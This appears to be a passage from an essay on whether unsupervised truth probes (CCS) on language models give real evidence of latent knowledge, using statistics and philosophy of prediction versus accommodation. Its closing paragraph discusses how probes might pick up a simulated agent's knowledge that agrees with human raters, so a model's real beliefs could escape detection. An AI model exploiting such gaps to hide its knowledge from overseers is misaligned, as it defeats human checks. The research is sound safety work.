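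Because both probes answer the same questions, we can compare them more sharply by looking only at the questions on which they disagree, since the others don't show which probe is better. Suppose both are right on 68 questions, only logistic regression is right on 16, and only CCS is right on 3, which gives the totals of 84 and 71. If the probes were equally good, each of the 19 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and logistic regression would be right on 16 or more of them about once in 450 tries.

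These results concern accuracy only on questions like those in the test. A supervised probe may have learned a habit of the people who labelled its training dataset, which CCS couldn't have learned from labels because it was trained without them. This is a good reason to expect the two probes to differ on other kinds of question, but a test on the same kind of question doesn't measure that difference.

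### Prediction as a guard against overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober offer an explanation of why prediction seemed better than fitting. In their example, a scientist named Annie builds her theory from all the data, while another, Penny, builds hers from one part and then predicts the rest. If Penny's theory had captured noise in her part of the data, her predictions would suffer, so their success gives an onlooker evidence that she struck a sensible balance between simplicity and fit. Annie's close fit gives no such evidence, because her theory would have matched the data well whether or not it had captured noise.

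Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when its methods fail to guard against overfitting. If Annie penalised complexity while fitting her theory to the data, she may be as safe as Penny. For probes, this means using labels is harmless if the researcher has some protection against fitting accidental patterns in them. A held-out test set is one such protection, and the supervised probe of 2022 had one.

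Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, objects to inferring how Penny worked from her success. According to Lee, the core of the argument is two likelihood inequalities, claims that a piece of evidence is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Lee sees no good reason to think the second inequality is true, and adds that the argument has a surprising implication that favours accommodation.

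Success on held-out labels is evidence that a probe balances simplicity and fit only if such success is more probable for a probe with that balance than for one that overfits. This is true by definition if "overfits" means "does worse on new examples", but if it means "matches its training labels exactly, accidents included", it is an empirical claim that can be false. *What is overfitting* (2021) separates two concepts of overfitting and connects them to the dispute over prediction. Benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still does well on new data, is puzzling under only one of them. On UnifiedQA, a probe with 2,048 weights and 600 examples got almost 90% of the held-out labels right, although it looks like a clear case of bad balance.

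Lee's objection weakens the general argument more than it weakens the case for held-out tests. Penny's onlookers have to infer how she worked because they have no other evidence. Researchers can get a probe's accuracy from its held-out score without judging how well somebody balanced simplicity against fit.

### What fitting costs on Akaike's score

There are also ways to guard against overfitting without setting any labels aside. The one that philosophers discuss most comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It starts from the log-likelihood, which for a probe is the sum of ln(p) over all the training labels, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Akaike's score subtracts the number of fitted parameters, k:

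score = log-likelihood − k

If all the labels were coin tosses, there would be nothing to find, but fitting k weights would still raise the log-likelihood on the training labels by about k/2, because the weights would fit chance patterns in them. On a fresh set of labels of the same size, the same weights would lower the log-likelihood by about k/2. The training fit therefore overstates the log-likelihood on new labels by about k, which is why the score subtracts k.

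The theorem behind the score assumes many more labels than parameters, so it doesn't apply to a probe on whole activation vectors. A probe on two joined UnifiedQA vectors would have 2,048 weights and a constant. It could push its log-likelihood on 600 labels almost to zero, which would give a score of about −2,049. A coin flip, with no fitted parameters, scores 600 × ln(0.5), or −416. Using the score anyway would rank one of the most accurate probes in the 2022 experiment far below a coin flip.

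Researchers can avoid this by first reducing the number of dimensions in the data. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, in order, and computing them requires no labels. If each contrast pair is reduced to its position on the first 50 components, the probe has 50 weights and a constant, so k is 51, with almost 12 labels per parameter. The log-likelihoods below are invented, apart from the coin's. The CCS figure corresponds to 71% accuracy and includes one number fitted to the labels. That number sets how confident the verdicts are, and would reverse them if it were negative.

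| Probe | Numbers fitted to labels | Log-likelihood on 600 labels | Akaike's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | −416 | −416 |
| CCS | 1 | −361 | −362 |
| Logistic regression, 10 components | 11 | −270 | −281 |
| Logistic regression, 50 components | 51 | −240 | −291 |

The probe on 50 components fits best, but the probe on 10 scores better because its simplicity more than makes up for its worse fit. CCS loses one point for fitting, compared with 51 for the larger supervised probe. If CCS deserves credit for not having used the labels, that 50-point difference is a reasonable measure of how much. CCS still scores worse than the larger supervised probe, which fits 121 points better. It would score better if the gap in fit were less than 50 points.

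The size of the deduction is disputed. In *Bayes not Bust!*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy argue that Akaike's criterion is inadequate for many statistical problems and defend a rival called minimum message length. It rates a hypothesis by the length of the message needed to state the hypothesis and then to state the data with its help. In large samples, criteria of this type subtract roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of labels for every fitted number, which is about 3.2 points each with 600 labels. With that deduction, the 50-component probe drops to about −403, behind CCS at −364, while the 10-component probe stays ahead at −305. Testing on fresh labels avoids the dispute, since neither rule applies a deduction to a frozen probe.

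The deduction for adjustable parameters can be evaded. Someone could fit the 50-component probe to the labels, write down the resulting 51 numbers, and present them as a new model with nothing left to adjust. This model would have the same log-likelihood, −240, and no parameters to subtract, so it would score better than everything in the table. Philosophers call this the sub-family problem, after a 1994 paper by Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that balancing fit against simplicity works only if there is a positive reason to consider each model independently of the current data. CCS meets this requirement because its demand for consistent and confident verdicts came before the labels, whereas the rewritten probe was chosen only because it fit them, even though both are fixed lists of weights when scored.

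Norton's *Model Selection* argues more broadly from the same literature that simplicity is not in itself a reason to favor a theory, but stands in for background facts. This seems right for probes. A direction with few fitted numbers is safer because fewer of them could have been fitted to chance patterns in the labels, not because simplicity itself makes the direction more likely to track truth. Judging how many could have been requires knowing how somebody found the direction.

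### A hundred labels to spend

Labels are often scarce, so researchers have to decide whether to train with them or keep them for checking. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this with Burns in the comments on Burns's post explaining the aims of CCS. Christiano thought unsupervised methods were mainly useful for validation. He wrote that a method is more likely to work if it also receives whatever labels there are, but that if it needs them to perform well, one should probably assume it is overfitting. He wasn't sure whether it was better to train on consistency and validate with labels, or to train on labels and validate with consistency.

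Burns largely agreed about validation but didn't see what the second arrangement would look like. He didn't think anyone would learn much from training a supervised probe and then finding that its outputs were consistent. His doubt looks justified, because many features other than truth are consistent in this sense, and a supervised probe that had picked up one of them would also pass the check. Checking a consistency-trained probe against labels is a stricter test.

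The invented figures for the 10-component probe allow a rough estimate of the trade-off with 100 labels. With unlimited labels for fitting, the probe's average loss, −ln(p), on new labels would be about 0.46. Fitting its 11 numbers to only n labels adds about 11/(2n) to this loss. Giving every label a probability of 0.5 would produce a loss of 0.69. The last column shows the margin of error for a 95% interval, assuming the probe is right about three-quarters of the time.

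| Labels for training | Labels for checking | Expected loss per new label | Margin of error on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CCS) | 100 | 0.60 | ±8.5 points |
| 20 | 80 | 0.73 | ±9.5 points |
| 50 | 50 | 0.57 | ±12 points |
| 80 | 20 | 0.53 | ±19 points |
| 100 | 0 | 0.51 | no check |

The row with 20 training labels is the least trustworthy, since the estimate assumes many labels per fitted number. Even so, fitting 20 labels is weak evidence, because by Cover's formula 11 adjustable numbers can fit 68% of all labellings of 20 points. With 50 training labels, the supervised probe is already slightly ahead of CCS, though we know less precisely how good it is. This lead depends on the probe having few weights. If it had used 50 components, training on 50 labels would have given an expected loss of about 0.95, far worse than flipping a coin, and CCS would have been the better choice.

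Cross-validation reduces the trade-off between using labels to fit a probe and keeping them to test it. With 100 labels split into ten equal batches, each probe is fitted to 90 labels and tested on the other ten, so every label tests a probe that wasn't fitted to it. The scores are not quite independent, and they belong to ten slightly different probes, but for questions of the same kind, withholding labels from training has little further benefit.

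Christiano warned about methods that need labels to do well. A large improvement from labels could come from overfitting, but he also noted that logistic regression probably learns something about what the task is asking. A film review doesn't settle whether "positive" refers to the film or to the tone of the writing, but a few labels might. Held-out labels can show that the improvement is real for film reviews. Christiano thought the central question was whether the model represents truth simply enough for both supervised and unsupervised methods to work well, rather than which kind of method to use.

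### Random directions instead of coins

So far the useless probe has been a coin, which is too generous to CCS. A coin's errors on different questions are independent, but a random direction's errors are correlated because activations have structure. If a random direction happens to separate positive film reviews from negative ones, it will get most reviews right or most wrong, depending on its sign. The average score over many random directions with random signs is still 50%, but a single direction can score far above or below that.

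An idealised model shows how far. CCS answers "Yes" whenever the "Yes" vector scores higher than the "No" vector, so only the difference between the two vectors matters. Let V be the amount of variation in these differences that comes from truth, and W the amount that comes from everything else. Suppose that the other variation is bell-shaped and spread over many dimensions. If we always turn a random direction the right way round, its average accuracy is

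½ + arctan(√(V/W))/π

This gives 53% when truth accounts for 1% of the variation, 60% when it accounts for 10%, and 75% when it accounts for half.

Roger measured the accuracy of random directions by scoring CCS probes at their random starting weights, without any training. These weights were drawn from a normal distribution and rescaled to a standard length. He tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J with ten random seeds, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. As in the original experiment, he reversed the answers of any probe that scored below 50%. The random probes averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. The reversal can't account for much of that, since on 400 questions it would raise the average accuracy of random guessing only to about 52%. CCS and logistic regression both did better than lucky random directions would, and Roger concluded that future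 work should compare probes with random directions rather than with 50%.

In a reply, Burns agreed that the baseline was a good point but doubted that random directions do so well on most models and datasets. He noted that UnifiedQA's developers had trained it to answer questions, so truth should be unusually prominent in its activations, and he recalled getting close to 50% from random directions in one of his own earlier tests. He also thought Roger understated the result, because going from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors. Both points are fair, and Roger's choice of datasets also favoured the random probes, since a supervised probe already did well on all of them. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* later used Roger's baseline as the floor in its own experiments.

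The new baseline makes q much larger. In the idealised model, when truth accounts for half of the variation, a random direction with a frozen sign is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100 on 100 questions. Of these 101 scores, 30 are 71 or higher, so q is about 30%, compared with 0.0016% for a coin. If someone initially gives CCS a 20% chance of being a reliable method, then by Maher's formula a match of 71 would raise that to 99.99% if the alternative is a coin, but only to 46% if it is a random direction. A match of 95, which only 6% of random directions would equal or beat, would raise it to 81%.

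The weaker figures apply to the claim that CCS is good at finding truth directions, and they don't reduce the evidence that the direction it found is accurate. A random direction that matches 75% of a large set of fresh labels is right about three-quarters of the time on such questions, and if it scored higher than CCS there, it would be the better probe to use. Its success shows that accurate directions were easy to find in that model and on those questions, so CCS's success owed less to its method.

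## Where labels enter a label-free method

All of these calculations assume that the labels in a test had no influence on the CCS probe beforehand. The CCS loss contains no labels, but an experiment involves many choices besides the loss, and researchers who have labels often use them. Some of these uses push the reported score above the probe's real accuracy. Others leave the score correct but narrow what it is evidence for, usually because nobody could make the same choice on questions without labels. The 2022 experiment by Burns and colleagues went through these steps:

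| Step | Did labels play a part? |
|---|---|
| Training the language model | Yes, for at least four of the six models |
| Writing the two possible answers | Yes, for two of the ten datasets |
| Drawing the examples | Yes, to balance the two answers |
| Choosing which part of the model to read | No, the CCS loss decided |
| Subtracting the averages | No |
| Fitting ten probes and keeping one | No, the CCS loss decided |
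| Choosing the sign | Yes, the labels of the test set |
| Scoring | Yes, necessarily |

### Which end is true

The CCS loss does not determine the probe's sign, meaning which of its two outputs stands for "true", so Burns and colleagues compute the accuracy both ways on each test set and report the higher figure. They therefore use the same labels to choose the sign and to score the probe, and no CCS score can fall below 50%.

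Two labels are enough to show how this helps a useless probe. A coin matches both of them a quarter of the time and neither of them a quarter of the time, and after the choice of sign both outcomes count as 100%. The other half of the time it matches one, which counts as 50%, so its average score is 75%. With n labels the average is about

½ + 1/√(2πn)

This gives 52% for a test with 400 questions (as in most of the datasets), 53% for one with 200 (as in the smallest), and 59% for one with only 20.

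An accurate probe gains almost nothing from taking the better sign, because a probe with a true accuracy of 71% will practically never score below 50% on 400 questions. CCS's 71.2% average is therefore too high by at most a point or two, and only because of datasets on which the probe was close to guessing.

Using labels to choose each direction's sign raises the accuracy of random directions by more than it would if their errors were independent. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) report that random directions averaged 64% accuracy over five datasets and three language models, and 73% on DeBERTa. With random signs the overall average would have been 50%, so labels added 14 points.

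CCS depends just as much on labels to choose the sign. It starts from random weights, so about half of its runs should end up with true and false swapped. Without labels, a user would have a probe that was right either 71% or 29% of the time, and wouldn't know which. Choosing the sign with labels hardly inflates the score, but it means that a match is evidence only that true and false statements separate along this direction, not that CCS can identify the true ones.

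When labels are available, a few are enough to choose the sign. For a probe with 71% accuracy, a majority vote of 25 labels picks the right sign about 99% of the time, and the remaining labels can then be used to measure accuracy without inflating it. Questions that humans can't answer have no such labels, so the sign would have to come from easier questions, which assumes that the direction points the same way for both. Choosing the sign again for each test set hides any failure of this assumption. A supervised probe takes its sign from its training labels, so if that sign is wrong for a new kind of question, the error shows up as a score below 50%.

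The choice of labels used to set the sign can also matter. One experiment in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* uses a prompt describing a character called Alice, who names the topic of a text correctly unless the text is about a company. Half of the texts are about companies. A probe that followed Alice's answers would be wrong on those texts and right on the rest, so labels from the whole set couldn't determine its sign. The researchers set the sign using only labels from the texts on other topics, which made errors on the company texts visible.

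### Finding the sign with "and"

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe a way to find the sign without labels, using sentences joined by "and" or "or". Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" and "Snakes are mammals" at opposite ends of its line. If one is true and the other false, then "Cats are mammals and snakes are mammals" is false, whichever one is true, so the end where CCS puts this sentence is the false end. The same sentence with "or" should land at the true end. Negation can't identify the sign, because a statement and its negation still have opposite values if we swap "true" and "false" everywhere.

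A rough calculation suggests the method could work with a mediocre probe. If the probe is right 71% of the time and half of all statements are true, about 79% of the "and" sentences formed in this way would be false. If the probe is also 71% accurate on these longer sentences, it would place about 62% of them at the false end. A hundred sentences would then nearly always give the right sign.

The second condition is the doubtful one, because the language model has to work out whether the combined sentence is true and represent the result along the same direction as for simple statements. Burns and colleagues say only that this way of choosing the sign works in principle, and they used labels instead for simplicity.

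### Questions prepared by someone who knew the answers

Writing a contrast pair normally takes no labels. But in two of the ten datasets the task is to identify a text's topic, from four options in one and fourteen in the other. To turn these into questions with two answers, Burns and colleagues paired the correct topic, taken from the label, with a random wrong one and shuffled the two. This guaranteed that exactly one half of each contrast pair was true, as CCS assumes. Drawing both topics at random would have needed no labels, but with fourteen topics both would have been wrong six times out of seven.

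Because of the shuffling, the labels don't tell the probe which answer is right, so the score isn't inflated. But it measures performance on an easier task than naming the topic, and setting that task requires someone who knows the answer. Canavan and colleagues do something similar with GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, by keeping one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem.

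Balancing the answers matters more, because CCS subtracts averages. In an invented example, suppose that once the effect of the wording is gone, questions with the right answer "Yes" lie around +1 and questions with the right answer "No" around −1, with bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 0.5. In a balanced set the average is 0, and cutting at zero gets 98% of the questions right. If 90% of the answers are "Yes", the average is 0.8. Subtracting it moves the "Yes" questions to 0.2 and the "No" questions to −1.8. Cutting at zero then gets only 66% of the "Yes" questions right and 69% of all questions, while a probe that always answered "Yes" would score 90%. If every answer is "Yes", the subtraction removes truth altogether. (With real data the damage varies: Canavan and colleagues found that CCS did much worse when all the solutions in its training set were correct, but not when all were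 incorrect.)

A score on balanced data is correct for balanced data, and balancing the data requires labels or a good guess at them. The balance doesn't explain CCS's lead over calibrated prompting, though, since calibration also relies on it.

Canavan and colleagues measure performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which avoids the problem of the cut. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4 and three false ones score 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Reversing the probe would make it 0.11. Moving all the scores up or down by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC, so in the invented example it is above 0.99 for both the balanced and the unbalanced set.

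They also use AUROC to choose the sign of their unsupervised probes. Choosing the sign on the same statements used for scoring gives a useless probe an average AUROC of about 0.52 with 200 true and 200 false statements, and about 0.61 with ten of each, rather than 0.5. Choosing the sign by accuracy inflates accuracy in much the same way. Even a probe with a perfect AUROC needs a threshold to classify statements as true or false, and setting that threshold requires either labels or an assumption about how many statements are true.

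### Prompts, datasets and layers

Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS needs much data by training it on as little as one contrast pair. For each model and dataset, they trained on only the prompt that gave the model's own answers the highest accuracy, and they needed labels to find it. The labels scored the model's answers rather than the probe's, but a prompt that produces accurate answers may well also make truth easier to find in the activations. The experiment shows that CCS can often do well with little data and a good prompt, though a user without labels wouldn't know which prompt was good. This doesn't affect the main results, which come from all the prompts.

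*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* reports accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, for three reasonable prompt wordings. The default wording did worst on the largest model tested, and there was no principled way to tell in advance which wording would best elicit what the model knows. Anyone who runs all three and reports the best is using labels to choose the wording, since measuring accuracy requires them.

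*Challenges* uses only three of the ten original datasets. It left the others out for legal reasons or because CCS and related methods had done badly on them in 2022. Such omissions can change an average considerably. In Fry and colleagues' results on DeBERTa, CCS scored 95.5%, 94.8%, 80.8%, 66% and 50% on five datasets, an average of 77.4%. Leaving out the worst raises the average to 84.3%. The selection in *Challenges* was reasonable because the paper aimed to find settings in which CCS works and then show how a change in the prompt can break it, but its averages would be a poor guide to how CCS does on a new dataset.

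That paper also reports training accuracy for logistic regression, so its supervised "ceiling" measures how well the probe fits labels it was trained on. Comparing CCS with this ceiling does mean comparing a match to unseen labels with a fit to seen ones, which favors the supervised probe. Whether the questions come from the training set matters less for CCS, because it never used their labels.

Researchers also have to pick a layer, and they often do so with the help of labels:

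- Burns and colleagues used the last layer for simplicity, although CCS did better on middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA.
- *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* uses a layer three-quarters of the way through the model, because probes had been more accurate in the later half in preliminary tests. It also reports results for earlier and later layers.
- Canavan and colleagues use the layer on which CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K.

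The last choice raises the CCS score on GSM8K somewhat, by an amount that depends on how many layers were compared. It also favours CCS over the other probes, which might have done better at a different layer. The procedure is fair on the other datasets, because a user could also choose a layer on labelled mathematics problems and then apply the probe to questions without labels, but the score is then for CCS combined with a labelled set of mathematics problems.

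### One number that needs labels

Fry and colleagues proposed a replacement for the CCS loss:

L = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

σ_d² measures how far apart the two halves of each pair lie along a direction, and σ_m² measures how far the pair as a whole lies from zero. The loss rewards large separations and well-centred pairs, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. The formula contains no labels, but someone has to choose λ, and labels can enter through that choice.

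They chose it in two ways. First, they took the value that gave directions most similar to those of CCS, which requires no labels. The resulting probes averaged 71.8% on the test questions. Second, they used the 600 training labels, trying eleven values with three probes each and then searching again around the best one. These probes averaged 75.6%. Using labels to set this one number therefore raised the average by almost four points.

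When λ is 0, minimizing the loss finds the direction with the largest separations, which is nearly the same as the first principal component of the differences between the halves. When λ is close to 1, the loss behaves much like CCS. Using labels to choose λ often gave a value near one of these extremes, so the labels mostly served to select between two label-free methods for each dataset. The principal component alone averaged 73.1%, so about two and a half of the four points required labels.

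The labels used to choose λ were separate from those used to test the probe, so the score of 75.6% isn't inflated. But using labels to choose λ makes the method lightly supervised. Fry and colleagues acknowledge that their loss currently needs labels, and suggest that a few might be enough.

### Choices that use no labels

Keeping the lowest-loss run out of ten doesn't use the labels, and that holds however many runs there are. Burns and colleagues also chose a learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, because it reliably led to a low loss. Three of their models have both an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, and they used the loss to choose between the two. None of these choices can inflate the score, and anyone could repeat them on unlabelled questions.

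Choosing by the loss may still select the worse probe. In 2022, the loss was lower on UnifiedQA's encoder, where CCS scored 82.1%, against 81.0% on the decoder. With a version of the same model and five datasets, Fry and colleagues measured 69% on the encoder and 83% on the decoder. The gap was widest on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Choosing the more confident probe there would have meant using the encoder's, which got 52% right, barely better than guessing, while the decoder's got 98% right.

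Reporting every run reveals such failures. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* gives results for all 50 starting points instead of only the one with the lowest loss, and in some experiments different starting points produced probes that tracked entirely different features.

### Methods that survive their benchmarks

Labels can also influence a method before anyone runs a given experiment. Burns and colleagues tested two other label-free methods besides CCS, one based on the first principal component and the other on a direction along which the data form two clusters. These methods averaged 70.1% and 70.2%, against 71.2% for CCS. Fry and colleagues later tested their new losses on five of the same ten datasets. Even if each probe is label-free, people use scores measured against labels to decide which methods to publish, improve and use again, and few would be discussing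 CCS if it had scored 52% in 2022.

Choosing the best-scoring method inflates its score very little with few methods and many labels. With the 3,800 test questions of 2022, keeping the best of three equally good methods would add less than a point. The choice does more to weaken later matches as evidence. If people use CCS because it did well on film reviews, another good result on film reviews is partly accommodation, even if nobody has used those reviews before, because it repeats the result for which they chose the method.

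Canavan and colleagues point out that the familiar benchmarks tend to have balanced answers, clear-cut questions and no feature more prominent than truth. Methods that do well on such benchmarks may depend on these conditions, and Canavan and colleagues warn that relying on them would probably lead to overoptimistic results.

### Labels inside the language model

A probe that uses no labels may still read activations that labels have shaped. The clearest case is T0, which was left out of the 2022 averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Such training adjusts a model's weights until it tends to produce the labelled answer, so its activations are likely to carry information about that answer. A CCS probe that matches the labels may therefore have recovered information that came from training on them.

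Under the definition by use, this is closer to accommodation than to prediction, because labels helped produce the activations from which CCS built its probe. The score can also overstate accuracy on new questions, since the model may have memorised some answers. But exposure to labels doesn't guarantee that CCS will find the labelled answers. On T0, it still trailed logistic regression by almost 13 points.

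UnifiedQA's developers had trained it on BoolQ, one of the ten datasets. This may have made an important difference, judging by figures from Fry and colleagues, although Burns and colleagues didn't expect it to. On UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS scored 98% on BoolQ, higher than on any of the other four datasets Fry and colleagues tested, including film reviews at 93%. On DeBERTa, it scored 66% on BoolQ and 96% on film reviews. If the training added 20 points on BoolQ, it would raise UnifiedQA's average over the ten datasets by two points.

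RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't easily answer questions from a prompt, so Burns and colleagues first trained both on a labelled dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. That dataset isn't among the ten used to test CCS, but two of the ten contain closely related questions. Burns and colleagues also ran CCS on a DeBERTa model without this extra training and got 93.7% accuracy on product reviews, almost the same as with it. So the labels weren't needed for judging reviews, but they may have helped with the related questions.

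All of these models also learned from large amounts of human writing, which contains many of the same judgements as the labels, such as reviewers saying whether they liked a film. This exposure is legitimate, and a truth probe would have little to find in a model that had learned nothing from people. But it makes agreement between the probe and the labels less of a coincidence, since both come from what people have written and believed. It gives CCS no advantage over logistic regression, because both probes use the same activations.

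## Choosing the best of many label-free candidates

With 32 layers, 16 wordings of each question and two possible signs, a researcher can get 1,024 candidate CCS probes from one language model without using labels. If she then scores them all against human labels and reports the best, its match with those labels is accommodation, even though she fitted no weights to them. How much evidence the match still provides depends on how many candidates and how many labels she had.

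### A thousand useless probes

Suppose that 1,000 candidates are all useless and that each one guesses independently of the others. With 50 labels, the chance that a particular candidate matches 36 or more is about one in 770. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 73%. The best candidate therefore tends to look respectable even though none of them has found anything. Its average score depends on both numbers:

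| Useless candidates | Best score on 50 labels | On 400 labels | On 3,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 54% | 51% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 58% | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 83% | 62% | 54% |

Adding labels shrinks the boost from picking the best candidate much faster than adding candidates increases it. Burns and colleagues had 3,800 test questions in total, so even the best of a million sets of random guesses would score far below the 71.2% that CCS averaged in 2022. With only 50 questions, the best of many such sets could reach 73% by luck.

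Under Maher's formula, matching the labels raises confidence less when the labels were used to choose the best of many candidates. A single coin matches 71 or more of 100 labels about once in 62,000 tries, so a score of 71 was enough to raise a 20% confidence in CCS to 99.99%. If 71 is the best score of 1,000 candidates, the chance of doing as well by luck is 1.6%, and confidence rises only to 94%. With a million candidates, at least one coin is practically certain to reach 71, so confidence stays at 20%, just as it does when a flexible supervised probe matches its own training labels.

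### A margin that grows with the candidates

The same reasoning gives a margin of error that holds for useful candidates as well as useless ones. It starts from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If a frozen probe answers n independent questions, the probability that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²)

With K candidates, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the K separate probabilities, or 2Ke^(−2nε²). Let δ be the risk of error that we are willing to accept. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives

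ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured accuracy is then within ε of its true accuracy, so the bound holds for the winner however the researcher picked it.

For 400 labels and a 5% risk, the margin is 6.8 percentage points for one candidate and 11.5 for 1,024. So if a frozen probe scores 71%, we can be fairly confident that its true accuracy is at least 64%. If the 71% belongs to the best of 1,024 candidates, we can claim only about 59%, which is still better than guessing. Because K, the number of candidates, appears inside a logarithm, keeping the margin at 6.8 points takes only about 75 extra labels each time K doubles, so 1,024 candidates need about 1,150 labels instead of 400.

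(Hoeffding's inequality is cautious. For a single probe that scores 71% on 400 questions, a more exact calculation gives a margin of about 4.5 points. The advantage of the formula is that it shows what each additional candidate costs.)

### Candidates that resemble one another

The formula counts 1,000 candidates as 1,000 separate chances to score well by luck. If the candidates are ten different probes with 100 copies of each, there are only ten chances, and the best score on 50 labels averages 61% instead of 73%.

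Real candidates are usually partly correlated, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations and two wordings of a question often lead to the same answer. If any two of 1,000 useless candidates give the same verdict on 75% of the questions, their scores have a correlation of 0.5. This shrinks the best candidate's average gain over chance by a factor of √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71. On 400 labels, the best candidate then averages 56%, about the same as the best of 55 independent candidates.

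*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that ten runs of CCS from different random starting weights returned roughly the same direction each time on datasets where the probes were accurate. Using labels to choose among those runs would have offered little opportunity for luck. The margin formula remains valid for correlated candidates like these, but the margin it gives is too wide, and counting layers and prompts is not enough to correct it.

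### From choosing to fitting

Choosing among K candidates takes log₂(K) bits, or yes-or-no decisions. Choosing a probe's sign takes one bit because there are two candidates, and choosing among 1,024 candidates takes ten. Supervised training can also be described as choosing from the very large set of probes that the weights allow. On a given set of questions, the number of different candidates is the number of ways the probe could label those questions.

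Cover's counting theorem gives the number of different ways a linear probe can label a set of questions. With 11 adjustable numbers (ten components and a constant), a probe can label 400 questions in about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways, or roughly 65 bits. With at least 400 adjustable numbers, it can produce all 2⁴⁰⁰ labellings.

| What the 400 labels decide | Bits | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.8 points |
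| The sign | 1 | 7.4 points |
| The best of 1,024 candidates | 10 | 11.5 points |
| The weights of a probe with 11 adjustable numbers | 65 | about 25 points |
| The weights of a probe that can fit any labels | 400 | 59 points |

The 25-point margin is only a rough guide, because the formula requires a list of candidates fixed before anyone sees the questions. Statistical learning theory has a version for fitted probes that uses similar counts and gives wider margins. The last row shows the extreme case, a probe that can produce every labelling. It will score 100%, and subtracting 59 points leaves 41%, which is worse than guessing.

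Prediction and accommodation are therefore the ends of a scale, at least when we measure accommodation by how much the labels determined the probe. A CCS probe whose layer and prompt were chosen using labels is much closer to the frozen probe than to a flexible supervised one. But to place it on the scale, we need to know how many candidates there were, not just that no labels entered the loss.

### How many truth-like features are there?

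Burns hoped the list of candidates would be short. He suggested that a future language model would represent only a few features that behave like truth, such as "what is actually true" and "what a human would say". Researchers could run CCS once, run it again while requiring a feature uncorrelated with the first, and continue until they had found them all. He usually imagined that picking the right one would then take one to three bits of information, which means two to eight candidates. He thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, wouldn't change much.

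Burns also proposed choosing among the remaining candidates without labels. On questions that the model can answer but no human can, a feature for "what a human would say" should give probabilities near 50%, while a feature for the model's own beliefs should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. One objection is that people are often confident when they are wrong. Burns replied that researchers could pick questions on which people have no real opinion. If that worked, later agreement with labels would still count as prediction, because no label would have influenced the choice.

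Choosing among the remaining candidates takes surprisingly few labels. Suppose one candidate is right 71% of the time and the others answer at random, independently of one another. To be 99% sure that the good one scores highest takes about 60 labels for two candidates, 100 for eight, 200 for 1,024 and 340 for a million. This is why Burns could treat ten bits (1,024 candidates) as hardly worse than three (eight candidates). But the calculation depends heavily on the other candidates being wrong half the time. If another candidate disagrees with the good one on only one labelled question in a hundred, only that question helps to separate them.

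Roger tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by running it 20 times and requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, removing the first direction lowered CCS's accuracy from 92% to 91%. He said that combinations of these directions often work well too, although he didn't publish the experiments supporting this. He concluded that at least 20 bits are needed to pick out the right direction, which would mean about a million candidates.

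Burns doubted that the candidates differed in any way that matters. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many boundaries can pass between them and sort nearly every statement the same way. The accuracies on these datasets support him, since two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time must agree on at least 83% of the questions. Roger also found that removing the single direction joining the average true statement to the average false one reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to chance. Burns took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. But directions that agree on familiar questions could still disagree on unfamiliar ones, and Roger's experiment didn't test that.

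Consistency alone can't keep the number small. Imagine a model that stores 100 unrelated facts on 100 separate axes, placing each statement at +1 and its negation at −1. Give each axis a weight of +1 or −1, in any combination, and the resulting probe gives opposite verdicts on every statement and its negation. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such probes, and only one of them is right about everything. Real models are unlikely to store facts this way, but they might store groups of facts, such as claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. With 20 groups there would again be about a million consistent probes. (It is no answer that a model has too few parameters to compute so many features. The probes here are only different ways of adding up features that the model has already computed.)

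Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, who proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss, raise two further doubts about the short list. They expect powerful models to simulate many other agents, including very capable ones, and to represent those agents' knowledge much as they represent their own. Some of these features might appear only with a particular prompt, so a researcher using one prompt couldn't be sure that the list included the model's own knowledge. The DeepMind researchers also see no obvious way to check which candidate on a short list is the model's knowledge, since a simulated agent could agree with human raters most of the time.

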